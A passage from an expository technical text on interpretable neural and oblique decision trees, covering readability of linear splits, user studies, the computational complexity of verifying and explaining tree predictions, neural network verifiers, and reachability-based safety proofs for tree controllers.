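Visible weights also made people worse at noticing mistakes. The model greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and people who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. The difference returned in the fourth experiment, but largely vanished when a message pointed out the unusual layout. The weights most likely distracted people from the apartment itself.

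Visible weights can still help people find errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Someone who audits a model in advance may therefore benefit from seeing its weights, even if a layperson who checks one prediction does not.

### A bridge policy that fits on one line

A linear node is easiest to read when its weighted sum already means something to the people who use it. US inspectors record what share of a bridge's steel girders is in each of four condition states, from best to worst. Agencies can combine these shares into a single "bridge health index" and act when it falls below a limit. California has used an index below 70 to flag bridges for major work.

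Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, trained a soft tree to choose one of five actions each year, from doing nothing to replacement. After they hardened and pruned it, a single linear node remained. It chooses repair if

5.72 × s1 − 0.663 × s2 − 3.88 ≤ 0

and routine maintenance otherwise, where s1 and s2 are the shares in the best and second-best states. In effect, the tree has learned its own health index and a limit for it.

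In 1,000 simulated runs, this policy's lifetime cost averaged 1,594 units per girder element, only 3.5% more than a neural network's with 4,745 parameters. In another 1,000 runs, it cost 1,591 units, compared with 1,759 and 2,133 for two conventional policies. The simulation relies on assumed costs and repair effects, so real savings could differ.

An engineer could summarize the rule as "repair when less than about 70% of the girders are in the best condition". The threshold for s1 depends only slightly on the state of the other girders. It is about 71% if they are all in the second-best state and about 68% if none are.

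A person can also see from the weights that the node sometimes orders less work for a bridge in worse condition. A bridge with 70% of its girders in the best state and 30% in the second-best scores −0.07 and gets repairs, while one with 70% in the best state and 30% in the worst scores 0.12 and gets only maintenance. Moayyedi and Yang show that an agency could add a node that orders rehabilitation whenever more than 10% of the girders are in the worst state, which would deal with this case. The extra node lowered the average cost from 1,591 to 1,561, though a difference this small could be due to chance. The same flaw would be much harder to find by inspecting the network's 4,745 parameters.

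Even here, correlated features make individual weights unreliable. The four shares always add up to 1, so only the differences between their weights are meaningful. For example, adding 0.663 to every weight and subtracting it from the constant leaves all decisions unchanged, but the score becomes 6.383 × s1 + 0.663 × s3 + 0.663 × s4 − 4.543, in which the two worst states seem to count in the bridge's favor.

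### What remains when the node is a network

With neural nodes, a person can still see which path an input took, count the classes on each side of a split and look at the inputs near its boundary. Li and colleagues distinguish between what a node separates and why it makes its decisions, and conclude that few neural trees explain the latter, because each decision comes from a small black box.

The difference matters because many rules can produce the same record. Suppose a node sends the training inputs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) right and (−1, −1) and (−2, −2) left. The tests x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0 both fit this record, but they send (3, −3) in opposite directions. The weights of a linear node would show which test it uses. With a neural node, a person would have to try new inputs and could never be sure that they had tried the right ones. Similarly, a node that separates images of animals from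 images of vehicles could be using their shapes or the grass and roads behind them.

A class record can still suggest a hypothesis to test. Li and colleagues trained a tree on CIFAR-10 in which some nodes matched ordinary categories such as "animal". If that label is right, the node should send an image of an elephant to the animal side even though the training data contain no elephants. But when Li and colleagues trained the same design from different starting weights, no internal node matched a recognizable category, and the tree was less accurate.

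The record is even less informative when the leaves hold classifiers instead of fixed outputs. These classifiers can identify members of one class even after a node sends them down different branches, so the node need not separate meaningful groups.

It is also harder to tell how far an input is from a neural node's boundary. For a linear node, the exact distance is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. A network's slope differs from piece to piece, so an input can score near zero and still be far from the boundary.

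A ReLU node has exact weights within each activation pattern, and a reader can extract them for a particular input. In the two-unit network relu(x1) + relu(x2) − 1, the input (0.5, −6) scores −0.5 and fails. The local weights are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, so they don't show that raising x2 to 1 would make the input pass by activating the second unit. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, have a similar limitation. Lipton warns that changing one pixel can produce a very different map.

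To state the node's whole rule, a reader would need the weights for every piece and a description of where each applies. The earlier network with two features and 20 hidden units had 91 pieces. A solver can instead look for an explanation that holds across the pieces, but this requires extra computation.

### A few complex nodes or a thousand simple ones

A large tree can be hard to understand even if each of its nodes is simple. Lipton argues that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and that no type of model is interpretable at every size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

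In *Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees*, Good, Kovach and colleagues (2023) argue for fewer, richer splits. On a wine dataset, their hard trees with linear splits averaged 2.0 splits and 98.3% accuracy, compared with 8.5 splits and 90.4% for ordinary trees. Their linear trees had fewer splits on seven of nine datasets, but the size of the reduction varied widely. On handwritten digits, the number of splits fell only from about 320 to 240.

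Comparing trees by their number of splits also favors trees with complex nodes, because the count doesn't include how much there is to read in each node. The wine data have 13 features, so two linear splits can have 26 weights, while the ordinary tree has eight or nine thresholds. Good and colleagues therefore penalize nonzero weights during training, and note that people may not consider linear splits interpretable unless most of the weights are zero.

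User studies suggest that the length of the path matters more than the size of the tree, at least for small trees. For *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues asked 69 researchers, IT specialists and students up to 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves that classified animals by simple features. The most important factor was the depth of the deepest leaf a person needed to answer the question. When people classified an animal, greater depth significantly increased answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons and perceived difficulty in 16. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but only on non-trivial questions.

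Accuracy also depended on the type of question. It was 97.6% when people classified animals, 87.7% when they identified which features would have to change to put an animal in another class, and 72.8% when they had to find an unusual property within a class, such as flightlessness in birds. On that last task, data-mining experts scored 89% and students 64%, so tests on experts alone may overstate how readable a tree is.

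A tree's size can still matter to a reader who needs to understand the whole tree. Most people would probably find the ten thresholds on one path of a balanced 1,024-leaf tree easier to follow than one network with 20 hidden units. But checking whether the tree ever approves an applicant under 20 could involve hundreds of leaves. Piltaver and colleagues' trees were far too small to show how well people can do such a check.

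A complex node helps the reader only if it has a short description that the reader can find. For the cross-polytope with ten features, the rule "the absolute values of the ten features add up to at most 1" describes the neural split completely, and few people would discover that rule by reading 1,024 linear tests. But this network's weights were picked by hand, and most of them are zero. A trained network could have nearly the same boundary with no zero weights, and its weights would give little hint of the rule.

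There is little direct evidence on how people handle richer tests. Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, trees, linear rules and simpler rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), and business students did best with the tables. Slack and colleagues tested a network outside a tree. Neither study shows whether a person would rather read three neural nodes or a hundred linear ones.

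### Are soft trees black boxes?

A soft tree might seem as opaque as a neural network even if all its splits are linear, because every input follows every path and so every parameter affects every output.

Essentially every node in a tree with sigmoid splits affects the output, because a sigmoid never reaches exactly 0 or 1. But every weight in a logistic regression also affects the output unless its feature is zero, and most people in Slack and colleagues' study could predict how a logistic regression would respond to a change. The size of each effect matters more. If a node sends 0.1% of an input down one branch and the leaves hold probabilities, nothing below that branch can change the output by more than 0.001.

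Moayyedi and Yang's experiments show how much this depends on training. They divided each node's score by a "temperature" before applying the sigmoid, so a lower temperature pushed the shares closer to 0 or 1. They trained trees with 63 linear splits on artificial data with two features and four classes, then hardened the trees. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 test examples that the trees classified correctly.

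| Temperature during training | Soft tree | Hard tree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.90 | 27.05 |
| 1 | 90.35 | 83.10 |
| 0.01 | 77.55 | 76.05 |
| lowered from 100 to 0.01 | 80.70 | 80.65 |
| lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85 | 91.80 |

At a temperature of 1, which gives the standard sigmoid, the two trees must disagree on at least 7% of the examples. A single path would falsely explain the soft tree's output for those inputs, so the objection is serious. When the temperature fell from 1 to 0.01 during training, the trees' accuracy differed by only one example in 2,000. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the trees agree on every input, but a single path probably explains most of that soft tree's decisions well.

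Good and colleagues' linear trees lost at most 1.9 percentage points when hardened on nine datasets, much less than the adaptive neural trees lost on SensIT.

A tree that hardens without loss can still be too large to read. Moayyedi and Yang say that their 63-node soft tree offers little or no interpretability, and hardening alone would still leave 63 linear tests to read. The bridge policy started as a soft tree with 9,216 parameters, but a penalty on the weights, followed by pruning, reduced it to one node and raised the average cost by about 1%. Before relying on a path to explain a soft tree's output, a user should check that the hard tree gives the same output and that the path carries most of the input's weight.

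## Proving properties of a single prediction

The path through a tree shows why an input reached its leaf, but not what would happen to untested inputs. A robustness check tests whether any change to an input below a chosen size alters the output. A counterfactual is the smallest change that alters the output. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values fix the output, whatever values the other features take.

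Robustness checks, counterfactuals and sufficient reasons all depend on whether some input in a given set reaches a leaf with a different label. A prediction is robust if no input near the original gets a different label. The counterfactual is the nearest input that does get a different label. A set of features is a sufficient reason for the prediction if every input that agrees with the original on those features gets the same label.

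Suppose a 20-year-old with no loan and a balance of 8,000 applies to the bank from the first section. The tree tests for a loan, then denies the application because the balance is below 10,354.5. It never tests age, but the applicant's age alone is a sufficient reason for the denial, because every path to approval requires an age above 26.5. The balance alone is also a sufficient reason. The loan status is on the path but doesn't affect the outcome, since this applicant would also have been denied with a loan. To be approved, the applicant would need to be older and have a higher balance. A path can therefore include features that don't affect the outcome and omit features that are enough to determine it.

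### The cost of checking one leaf

Assume that the tree is hard and has constant outputs, that each feature can take any value within a range, and that the set of inputs is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature.

With axis-aligned splits, the leaf region is also a box. Two boxes overlap exactly when their ranges overlap on every feature, so a tree with 1,024 leaves and ten features needs at most 10,240 range comparisons. Finding the nearest counterfactual is almost as easy. For each leaf with another label, the smallest change moves each out-of-range feature just inside the leaf's range and leaves the other features unchanged. The nearest counterfactual is in the leaf that requires the smallest total change.

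With linear splits, the inequalities on the path and the limits of the box form one linear program (LP) per leaf. Finding the nearest counterfactual means minimizing the sum of the squared changes under the same inequalities. This is a convex quadratic program, which, like an LP, can be solved in polynomial time. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021), solve one such problem for each leaf with the desired label and keep the closest result. This method removes the uncertainty in advice based on a single node, because the inequalities cover every test on the path.

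The nearest input that passes may still be useless as advice. If distance is calculated with the balance in thousands, the nearest passing input for the applicant who scored −1 on the linear test in the previous section would require adding 198 to the account, aging two weeks and having 0.4 fewer late payments. A user can hold the age fixed by adding an equation, but requiring whole numbers of late payments turns the problem into an integer program, for which no polynomial-time method is known.

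Whole numbers can make even a tree of linear splits hard to check. In the problem known as 3-SAT, each clause lists three conditions, such as "A is true, B is false or C is true", and the task is to find out whether some assignment of true and false meets at least one condition in every clause. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a linear split can test the example clause:

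xA + (1 − xB) + xC ≥ 1

A chain with one such split per clause has a leaf that an input of zeros and ones can reach only if the formula has a solution. If the features can take fractional values, deciding whether the leaf can be reached is easy, because setting every feature to 1/2 gives 1.5 on each test, which is enough to pass. The guarantee of one LP per leaf therefore holds for trees that split on measurements such as balances and temperatures, but not for trees that combine many yes/no features in their splits.

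A neural split can enforce the zeros and ones by itself. For x between 0 and 1, relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) equals the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. For the example clause, relu(1 − xA − (1 − xB) − xC) measures how far the clause falls short. A single node can then test

0.1 − (sum of all distances) − (sum of all shortfalls) ≥ 0

Any solution of the formula scores 0.1 and passes. Conversely, if an input passes, each feature lies within 0.1 of a whole number and each clause's sum is at least 0.9. Rounding the features changes that sum by at most 0.3, so it stays at or above 0.6. The rounded sum is a whole number, so it must be at least 1, and the rounded input solves the formula.

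One neural node with one hidden layer is therefore enough to make the check NP-hard, even for continuous features. The check is also in NP, because one LP can confirm the answer given the right activation pattern. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a set of test problems built in much the same way, where half of each network computes a formula and the other half keeps the inputs at 0 or 1.

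These complexity results also assume that each leaf predicts a constant. A linear classifier in a leaf only adds a few inequalities to the linear program, but a neural network in a leaf makes the problem NP-complete again, even if every split is linear.

### How many pieces a path can have

Consider a path with three neural nodes, each with one hidden layer of eight units. The 24 units have 2^24, or 16,777,216, conceivable activation patterns. Each unit switches on or off along a hyperplane in the input space, and 24 hyperplanes in n dimensions create at most

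C(24, 0) + C(24, 1) + … + C(24, n)

regions, where C(24, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 24. With two features, this is 1 + 24 + 276 = 301. In the worst case, checking the leaf takes one LP for every region. The times below assume a millisecond per LP.

| Features | Regions at most | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 301 | 0.3 seconds |
| 5 | 55,455 | 55 seconds |
| 10 | 4,540,386 | 76 minutes |
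| 24 or more | 16,777,216 | 4.7 hours |

Three linear splits would need a single LP in every row.

For a fixed number of features, the maximum number of regions grows only as a power of the number of units. With two features, doubling the units from 24 to 48 raises the maximum from 301 to 1,177. Small neural splits are therefore manageable in problems with few inputs.

The tree structure also limits the number of regions. A complete tree with three levels of these nodes has seven networks and 56 hidden units, but each path contains only 24 of those units. With ten features, the tree's eight leaves have at most 36 million regions in total, whereas a single hidden layer with all 56 units could have about 45 billion.

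### Converting the network into linear splits

Linear splits are easier to check than neural ones, but converting a neural split into a tree of linear splits can make it much larger. A neural split with 20 hidden units can represent the ten-feature cross-polytope, while a linear tree needs at least 1,024 splits. One can check whether a box around an input inside the cross-polytope contains any input outside it by checking each of the 1,024 tests separately. The time this takes is polynomial in the size of the tree, but the tree doubles in size with every added feature. With 40 features, the network has 80 hidden units and the tree has about 1.1 trillion splits.

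The conversion moves the work from checking the model to building it. No conversion can avoid this in general unless P = NP, because a fast way to turn any neural split into an equivalent tree of linear splits would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The conversion can still be worthwhile if the tree is small enough to build and there are many queries to answer. A query about a small box needs to follow only the branches that the box reaches.

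The cross-polytope network is easy to check without conversion. Within a box, |x1| + … + |x10| is largest when each feature is at whichever limit is farther from zero. If every feature ranges from −0.03 to 0.09, the largest sum is 0.9, so the whole box lies inside the class. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a particular network can be far easier to check than its number of pieces suggests.

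### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Modern verifiers try to cover many pieces with one proof. Bound propagation starts from the limits on the features and calculates limits on each unit, layer by layer, up to the output. If the output's lower limit is positive, every input in the box passes the test.

The simplest version treats the units as independent. In the box above, relu(x1) is at most 0.09 and relu(−x1) is at most 0.03, so the pair contributes at most 0.12. Ten such pairs contribute at most 1.2, so the lower limit on the network's output is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. This is below the true minimum of 0.1 because the calculation allows x1 to be 0.09 and −0.03 at the same time.

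The verifier can then split the problem on whether a unit is on or off. If relu(x1) is on, x1 lies between 0 and 0.09 and relu(−x1) is 0, so the pair contributes at most 0.09. If it is off, the pair contributes at most 0.03. The verifier calculates new limits for each half and splits again wherever they don't yet show whether the property holds. In this example, the proof takes 19 cases, compared with 1,024 possible combinations of signs.

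Tighter limits can make splitting unnecessary. A straight line through the ends of relu's graph over the interval gives relu(x1) ≤ 0.75x1 + 0.0225 and relu(−x1) ≤ −0.25x1 + 0.0225. Adding them gives 0.5x1 + 0.045, which is at most 0.09, and this proves the property. The calculation works without splitting because it accounts for both units' dependence on x1. CROWN, a widely used method, propagates linear limits of this kind.

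The combination of limits and splitting is called branch and bound. In outline, the procedure given by De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, works as follows:

1. Search for a counterexample, and stop if there is one.
2. Calculate limits for one of the open subproblems, and discard it if they prove the property there.
3. Otherwise, split it in two on a unit that could still be on or off, and go back to step 1.

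If no open subproblems remain, the property holds for every input in the set. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) note in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that the search tree can grow exponentially with the number of units, so verifiers split as rarely as they can.

Finding the nearest counterfactual takes a series of such searches. If it is known to lie within a distance of 1, ten robustness checks, each halving the remaining interval, determine its distance to within 0.001. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes how to save work by recording combinations of unit states that the verifier has found to be impossible. A combination that is impossible in one box is also impossible in any smaller box inside it, so the verifier can reuse these records there. Reuse made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

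The same idea should help with neural trees, although Elsaleh and colleagues did not test any. If a combination of unit states is impossible for inputs that reach a node, it is also impossible at every leaf below that node. A verifier could therefore record that combination once and reuse it across the whole subtree.

### What verifiers can handle now

Ladner and colleagues report how 13 verification tools performed in July 2026. The table shows the share of queries that the best tool answered correctly within the time limit, with either a proof or a counterexample.

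| Test set | Networks | Features | Queries | Solved by best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 300 units in six layers | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 128 units in one hidden layer | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| SAT ReLU (encoded 3-SAT formulas) | one hidden layer | 2–100 | 100 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
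| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million parameters | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, took less than 2.5 seconds on each of the first ten.

A network's size is only a rough guide to how hard a query is to solve. Some of the VGG-16 queries changed a single pixel, which leaves most of the network's units fixed. But the best tool solved only 63% of 60 queries about much smaller image networks, which the organizers had selected partly because α,β-CROWN had failed on some of them.

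Splitting matters even for small networks. One entrant, SuperSimple, used only counterexample search and bound propagation, without splitting. On safeNLP it found all 662 counterexamples that the best tools found, but proved only 161 of the 418 properties that hold.

The networks at a tree's nodes are usually small by these standards. A path through ten neural nodes with 20 hidden units each has 200 hidden units, fewer than an ACAS Xu network, and in one layer instead of six. Current tools could probably check one leaf of such a tree in seconds. Nodes that contain full image networks, such as the VGG-13 routers that Li and colleagues tested, are more like the image networks in the table, so verification is less certain to succeed.

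These tools cannot be applied directly to a hard neural tree, because they are built for a single network with no switching between parts. Ladner and colleagues describe a database index that was originally a tree of small networks, in which the first network chose which one to run next. The tools could not easily handle that choice, so the researchers who prepared the test trained one larger network instead.

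The tree can be checked leaf by leaf without retraining. The three eight-unit networks on a path can be combined into one network with 24 hidden units and three outputs. A verifier then checks whether any input in the set gives the three outputs the signs that lead to the leaf. A tree with 1,024 leaves may need up to 1,024 such queries, which would take about 34 minutes at two seconds each. For a small set of inputs, bounds on the upper nodes' outputs would often rule out whole subtrees and make the check much faster.

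Complex verifiers can also be wrong. On safeNLP, the competition penalized two established tools for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples, NeuralSAT 86 times and nnenum 54 times. α,β-CROWN received one penalty in the main part of the competition. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and received none.

A counterexample is easy to confirm by running it through the network, but a claim that none exists is harder to trust. Isac and colleagues work on verifiers that produce a proof for a separate, simpler program to check. The proof contains the tree of case splits and, for each final case, a set of multipliers that combine the inequalities into an obvious contradiction. These proofs are very large, and the researchers' best method removed 37% to 82% of the material on average, depending on the test set. For an axis-aligned tree,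 the whole verifier is a loop that compares ranges, so a programmer can check it by reading the code.

### Ensembles are hard to check too

The easy checks for axis-aligned splits apply to a single tree, but many of the most accurate models for tabular data are ensembles. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016) that finding an input that changes a tree ensemble's output is NP-complete.

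3-SAT again shows why an ensemble can be hard to verify even when each of its trees is trivial to check by itself. For each clause, a tree with three axis-aligned splits can vote "yes" if the clause holds and "no" otherwise. If there are 50 clauses, one adds 49 trees that always vote "no". The majority vote is then "yes" only if all 50 clause trees vote "yes", so finding an input with that output means satisfying the formula.

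Tree ensembles are difficult to verify because their leaves can combine in so many ways. Each region on which an ensemble's output is constant is the overlap of one leaf region from every tree. An ensemble of 25 trees with 1,024 leaves each has 2^250 conceivable combinations, though most are empty, as with activation patterns. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, developed a tool that explores the combinations and discards impossible ones early. They found it practical for up to 25 trees and depths of up to 20, on data with few features.

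Replacing a boosted ensemble with a neural tree therefore loses no guarantee of easy verification, because the ensemble had none. With continuous features, a single tree with linear splits is easier to verify than either, since it needs only one linear program per leaf. In Mao and Cao's experiments, such trees were nearly as accurate as a random forest of about 300 trees.

### Finding sufficient reasons

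A sufficient reason is "minimal" if no feature can be dropped from it and "minimum" if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. The amount of computation needed to find one depends heavily on which kind is sought.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, describe a simple way to find a minimal set of features whose values fix a tree's output. The procedure starts with all the features and tries removing them one at a time, putting a feature back only if the remaining ones no longer fix the output. For an axis-aligned tree, each check takes time proportional to the size of the tree, so the whole procedure is fast.

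Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, give the example of a tree that recognizes Cattleya orchids from four yes/no features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers and a growth habit called sympodial. For a plant with all four, the path tests every feature, but there are two minimal sufficient reasons:

- fragrant flowers and sympodial growth
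- one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth

The procedure ends with the three-feature reason if it drops fragrance first, and with the two-feature reason if it drops the number of leaves first. Both reasons are minimal, but only the shorter one is minimum. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimum sufficient reason for every axis-aligned tree.

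By contrast, the smallest set of features whose change can alter the output is easy to find. For yes/no features, each leaf with a different label gives one candidate, namely the features on its path whose required values differ from the input's. The minimal sets for the orchid are growth alone, fragrance with the number of leaves, and fragrance with flower size. Audemard and colleagues show that one can compute all such sets for an axis-aligned tree in polynomial time. A sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from each of these sets, since otherwise all the features in one set could change and alter the output. Finding the smallest collection of features that includes at least one from every set in a list is a well-known NP-hard problem.

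A prediction can also have a huge number of sufficient reasons. Audemard and colleagues found an MNIST image with 482,185,073,664 of them for a single tree, and two of those they displayed differed in many pixels. A user who sees only one may therefore get an arbitrary view of which features mattered. Audemard and colleagues suggest also reporting the features that appear in every sufficient reason and those that appear in none, which are easy to compute for such a tree.

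Relaxing the guarantee makes the problem harder. A user might accept features that fix the output for 95% of the other features' possible values, to get a shorter, easier-to-use explanation. Arenas and colleagues prove that once the required probability can be below 100%, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a minimal reason unless P = NP. Dropping features one at a time no longer works. In one of their examples, removing any one of the explanation's three features makes it fail, but removing all three makes it valid again.

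With linear splits and continuous features, the procedure still finds a minimal reason in polynomial time, using LPs for its checks. Finding a minimum reason is NP-hard, since axis-aligned trees are a special case. For a single linear node, though, even a minimum reason is easy to find. One calculates how much each feature could lower the score by varying over its whole range, then frees features in order, starting with the smallest possible drop, and stops when freeing the next one could make the test fail. Suppose an applicant passes with a score of 13, and varying the age, the late payments and the balance could lower it by 4.4, 10 and 20. One can free the age but not also the late payments, because together they could lower the score by 14.4. The late payments and the balance are therefore a minimum sufficient reason.

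Minimal explanations are harder to compute for ensembles than for single trees. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani et al., 2024) shows that several kinds can be computed in polynomial time for one axis-aligned tree. For a majority vote among trees, it is co-NP-hard to determine whether a sufficient reason of a given size exists, even if that size and the size of every tree are constant.

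With neural splits, each attempt to drop a feature requires an NP-complete check. De Palma and colleagues use this procedure on ReLU networks but limit how far each feature may change. If the verifier runs out of time on a feature, the usual method keeps that feature in the explanation, which can then become too large to be useful. For one MNIST image and a network with about 230,000 ReLU units, the explanation covered much of the picture.

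De Palma and colleagues instead divide the features into three groups: those the verifier proved irrelevant, those for which it found a counterexample, and those it could not settle. Unsettled features remain free to vary in later checks. On the same image, the features with counterexamples covered only a small area and pointed to a recognizable change from one digit to another. This is a large advance, because earlier methods for the strongest kind of explanation rarely worked on networks with more than tens of units.

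Small networks at the nodes should be easier to verify, but explaining one prediction may require many checks. For a neural tree with ten features and 512 leaves with a label other than the predicted one, finding one minimal sufficient reason could take 5,120 leaf queries, or almost three hours at two seconds each. Ruling out subtrees early would help less than in a robustness check, because as more features become free to vary over their whole range, fewer units stay fixed and the input box reaches more leaves.

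## Proving that a tree controller is safe over time

Whether a tree controller is safe depends on which states the system can reach while the tree controls it, because each decision changes the state in which the controller makes the next one. An action such as pushing a cart to the left is right in some states and disastrous in others, so checking the leaves one by one cannot prove the controller safe.

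Reachability analysis computes those states. It starts from a set S0 of possible starting states and applies the policy and the system's dynamics to all of them at once:

S(i+1) = all states f(s, π(s)) with s in S(i)

Here π(s) is the action that the policy π chooses in state s, and f gives the next state. If none of the sets from S0 to Sn contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for n steps.

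### One step with a two-leaf tree

Suppose a tree with a single test, x ≥ 0, controls a cart with position x and velocity v. The tree pushes the cart left (action −1) if x ≥ 0 and right (action +1) otherwise. At each step, the position changes by v and the velocity changes by the action. The cart can start at any position between −1 and 1, with any velocity between 0 and 1. These starting states form a box, which the test cuts in two at x = 0.

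| Piece | Action | Next position | Next velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from −1 to 0 | +1 | −1 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| x from 0 to 1 | −1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 0 |

The first of the two new boxes lies on both sides of x = 0, so the tree cuts it again at the next step, while the second lies on one side and stays whole. That makes three boxes after two steps, and the same calculation gives four after three steps. In the worst case, every box reaches every leaf at every step, so a tree with L leaves produces L^k boxes after k steps. With two leaves, that is about 10^60 boxes after 200 steps.

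In this example, the cut is exact, but the step adds states that the cart cannot reach on this branch. The states that follow from the first piece form a slanted parallelogram with half the area of the new box. One of the added states is position 1 with velocity 1. To have velocity 1 after the push, the cart must have been at rest before it, so it must already have been at position 1, which is outside the piece.

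The boxes contain every reachable state, so a "safe" verdict is a proof. An "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm, because the boxes can also contain states the system never reaches. These extra states can fall in leaves that the real system never reaches, which leads to more cuts and more boxes.

### No general method without a time limit

Axis-aligned trees are easy to check for a single prediction, but hard to check when they control a system over time. In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023), Schilling, Lukina and colleagues proved that deciding whether a tree controller is safe is undecidable without a time limit, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every tree and every system. With a time limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Such problems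 are at least as hard as any in NP, and most researchers believe they are harder. Both results hold even for axis-aligned trees and the simplest dynamics, in which the action alone determines how the state changes.

The problem is undecidable because a tree controller can simulate any program. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky showed that a program with only two counters can carry out any computation, provided it can add 1, subtract 1 and test whether a counter is zero. Suppose a system's state consists of two such counters and the current line number of the program. The tree can identify the line and test the counters with thresholds on single features, and the action at each leaf can update all three numbers as that line requires. The tree then executes one line of the program per step. If "unsafe" means reaching the program's last line, proving safety means proving that the program never stops,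 and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide whether that is true for every program.

Practical controllers are rarely this contrived. Schilling and colleagues found that the number of nodes is a poor predictor of how much computation verification takes. The computation depends most on how often the set of reachable states crosses a boundary between leaves. Usually the whole set fits into one leaf, and if it reaches several leaves with the same action, it doesn't need to be split.

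Some proofs hold for unlimited time. If all the states at the start of a step lie inside sets that the analysis has already explored, no new states can appear later. Schilling and colleagues used this to prove that a tree with two tests and three leaves keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart forever. This doesn't contradict the undecidability result, because for other trees the analysis may never reach a step where this happens.

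### Proofs for distilled trees

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trained neural networks to control a system and distilled them into axis-aligned trees. In its method, VIPER, the network labels the states that the current tree visits with the actions it would have chosen, and CART grows a new tree from all the states labelled so far. VIPER samples a state more often if a wrong action there would greatly reduce the reward. For the video game Pong, described by positions and velocities instead of pixels, this gave a tree with 769 nodes that played perfectly. An older method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes to play as well. Checking the robustness of one decision took under 3 seconds for the smaller tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the larger one.

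To prove safety over time, Bastani and colleagues wrote one large logical formula instead of computing sets. The formula contains a copy of the state for every time step and constraints that link each copy to the next through the tree and the dynamics. A solver then searches for values that meet all the constraints and lead to failure.

Bastani and colleagues tried this on a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces around a frictionless screen and the player loses if the paddle at the bottom misses it. A tree with 31 nodes had a perfect score in 50 test games, but the solver found a start near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Because the tree was readable, Bastani and colleagues could easily see that it took a plainly bad action in that region and fix it by adding a node at the top that chooses a safer one. The solver then proved,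 in under five seconds, that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies each time the ball returns, so the repaired tree never loses.

The result for the cart and pole is weaker. The solver took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps. The proof also uses a linear approximation of the physics, so it applies to a slightly different system from the one the tree controls.

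A formula over discrete steps can also miss a failure between two steps, such as a drone leaving its safe corridor and returning before the next check. Schilling and colleagues avoid this by following the set of possible states through continuous time. They represent the set as polynomials with a margin of error and replace it with boxes only when a test in the tree splits it. They distilled a network that flies a quadrotor into a tree with 177 nodes and proved that the tree keeps the drone in its corridor until it reaches the goal. The proof took 84 seconds according to their table and 6.5 minutes according to their text. Ivanov and colleagues had verified the original network in 2019, but they had to divide the starting set into 16 parts that took between 10 and 59 minutes each, or at least 2 hours and 40 minutes in total.

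Even at the slower of the two figures, the tree was more than 20 times as fast to verify as the network. Some of that difference may come from newer software and hardware. The tree is also a different controller, learned from only 500 of the network's decisions, so proving one safe does not prove the other safe. In a preliminary attempt, Schilling and colleagues could not use the method to verify a controller for a cart that has to swing up a pole from a hanging position.

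### Using failed proofs to train a safer tree

When a proof fails, the usual remedy is to train another policy and try the proof again. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the failed proof to retrain axis-aligned trees. Its verifier propagates sets of states, as in the cart example, and discards any set that lies inside another set produced by the same action. This slows the growth in the number of sets without losing any states. If a set becomes unsafe, the program traces it back several steps to a region that led to it. Half of the new training episodes then start in such regions, and the verifier checks the retrained tree.

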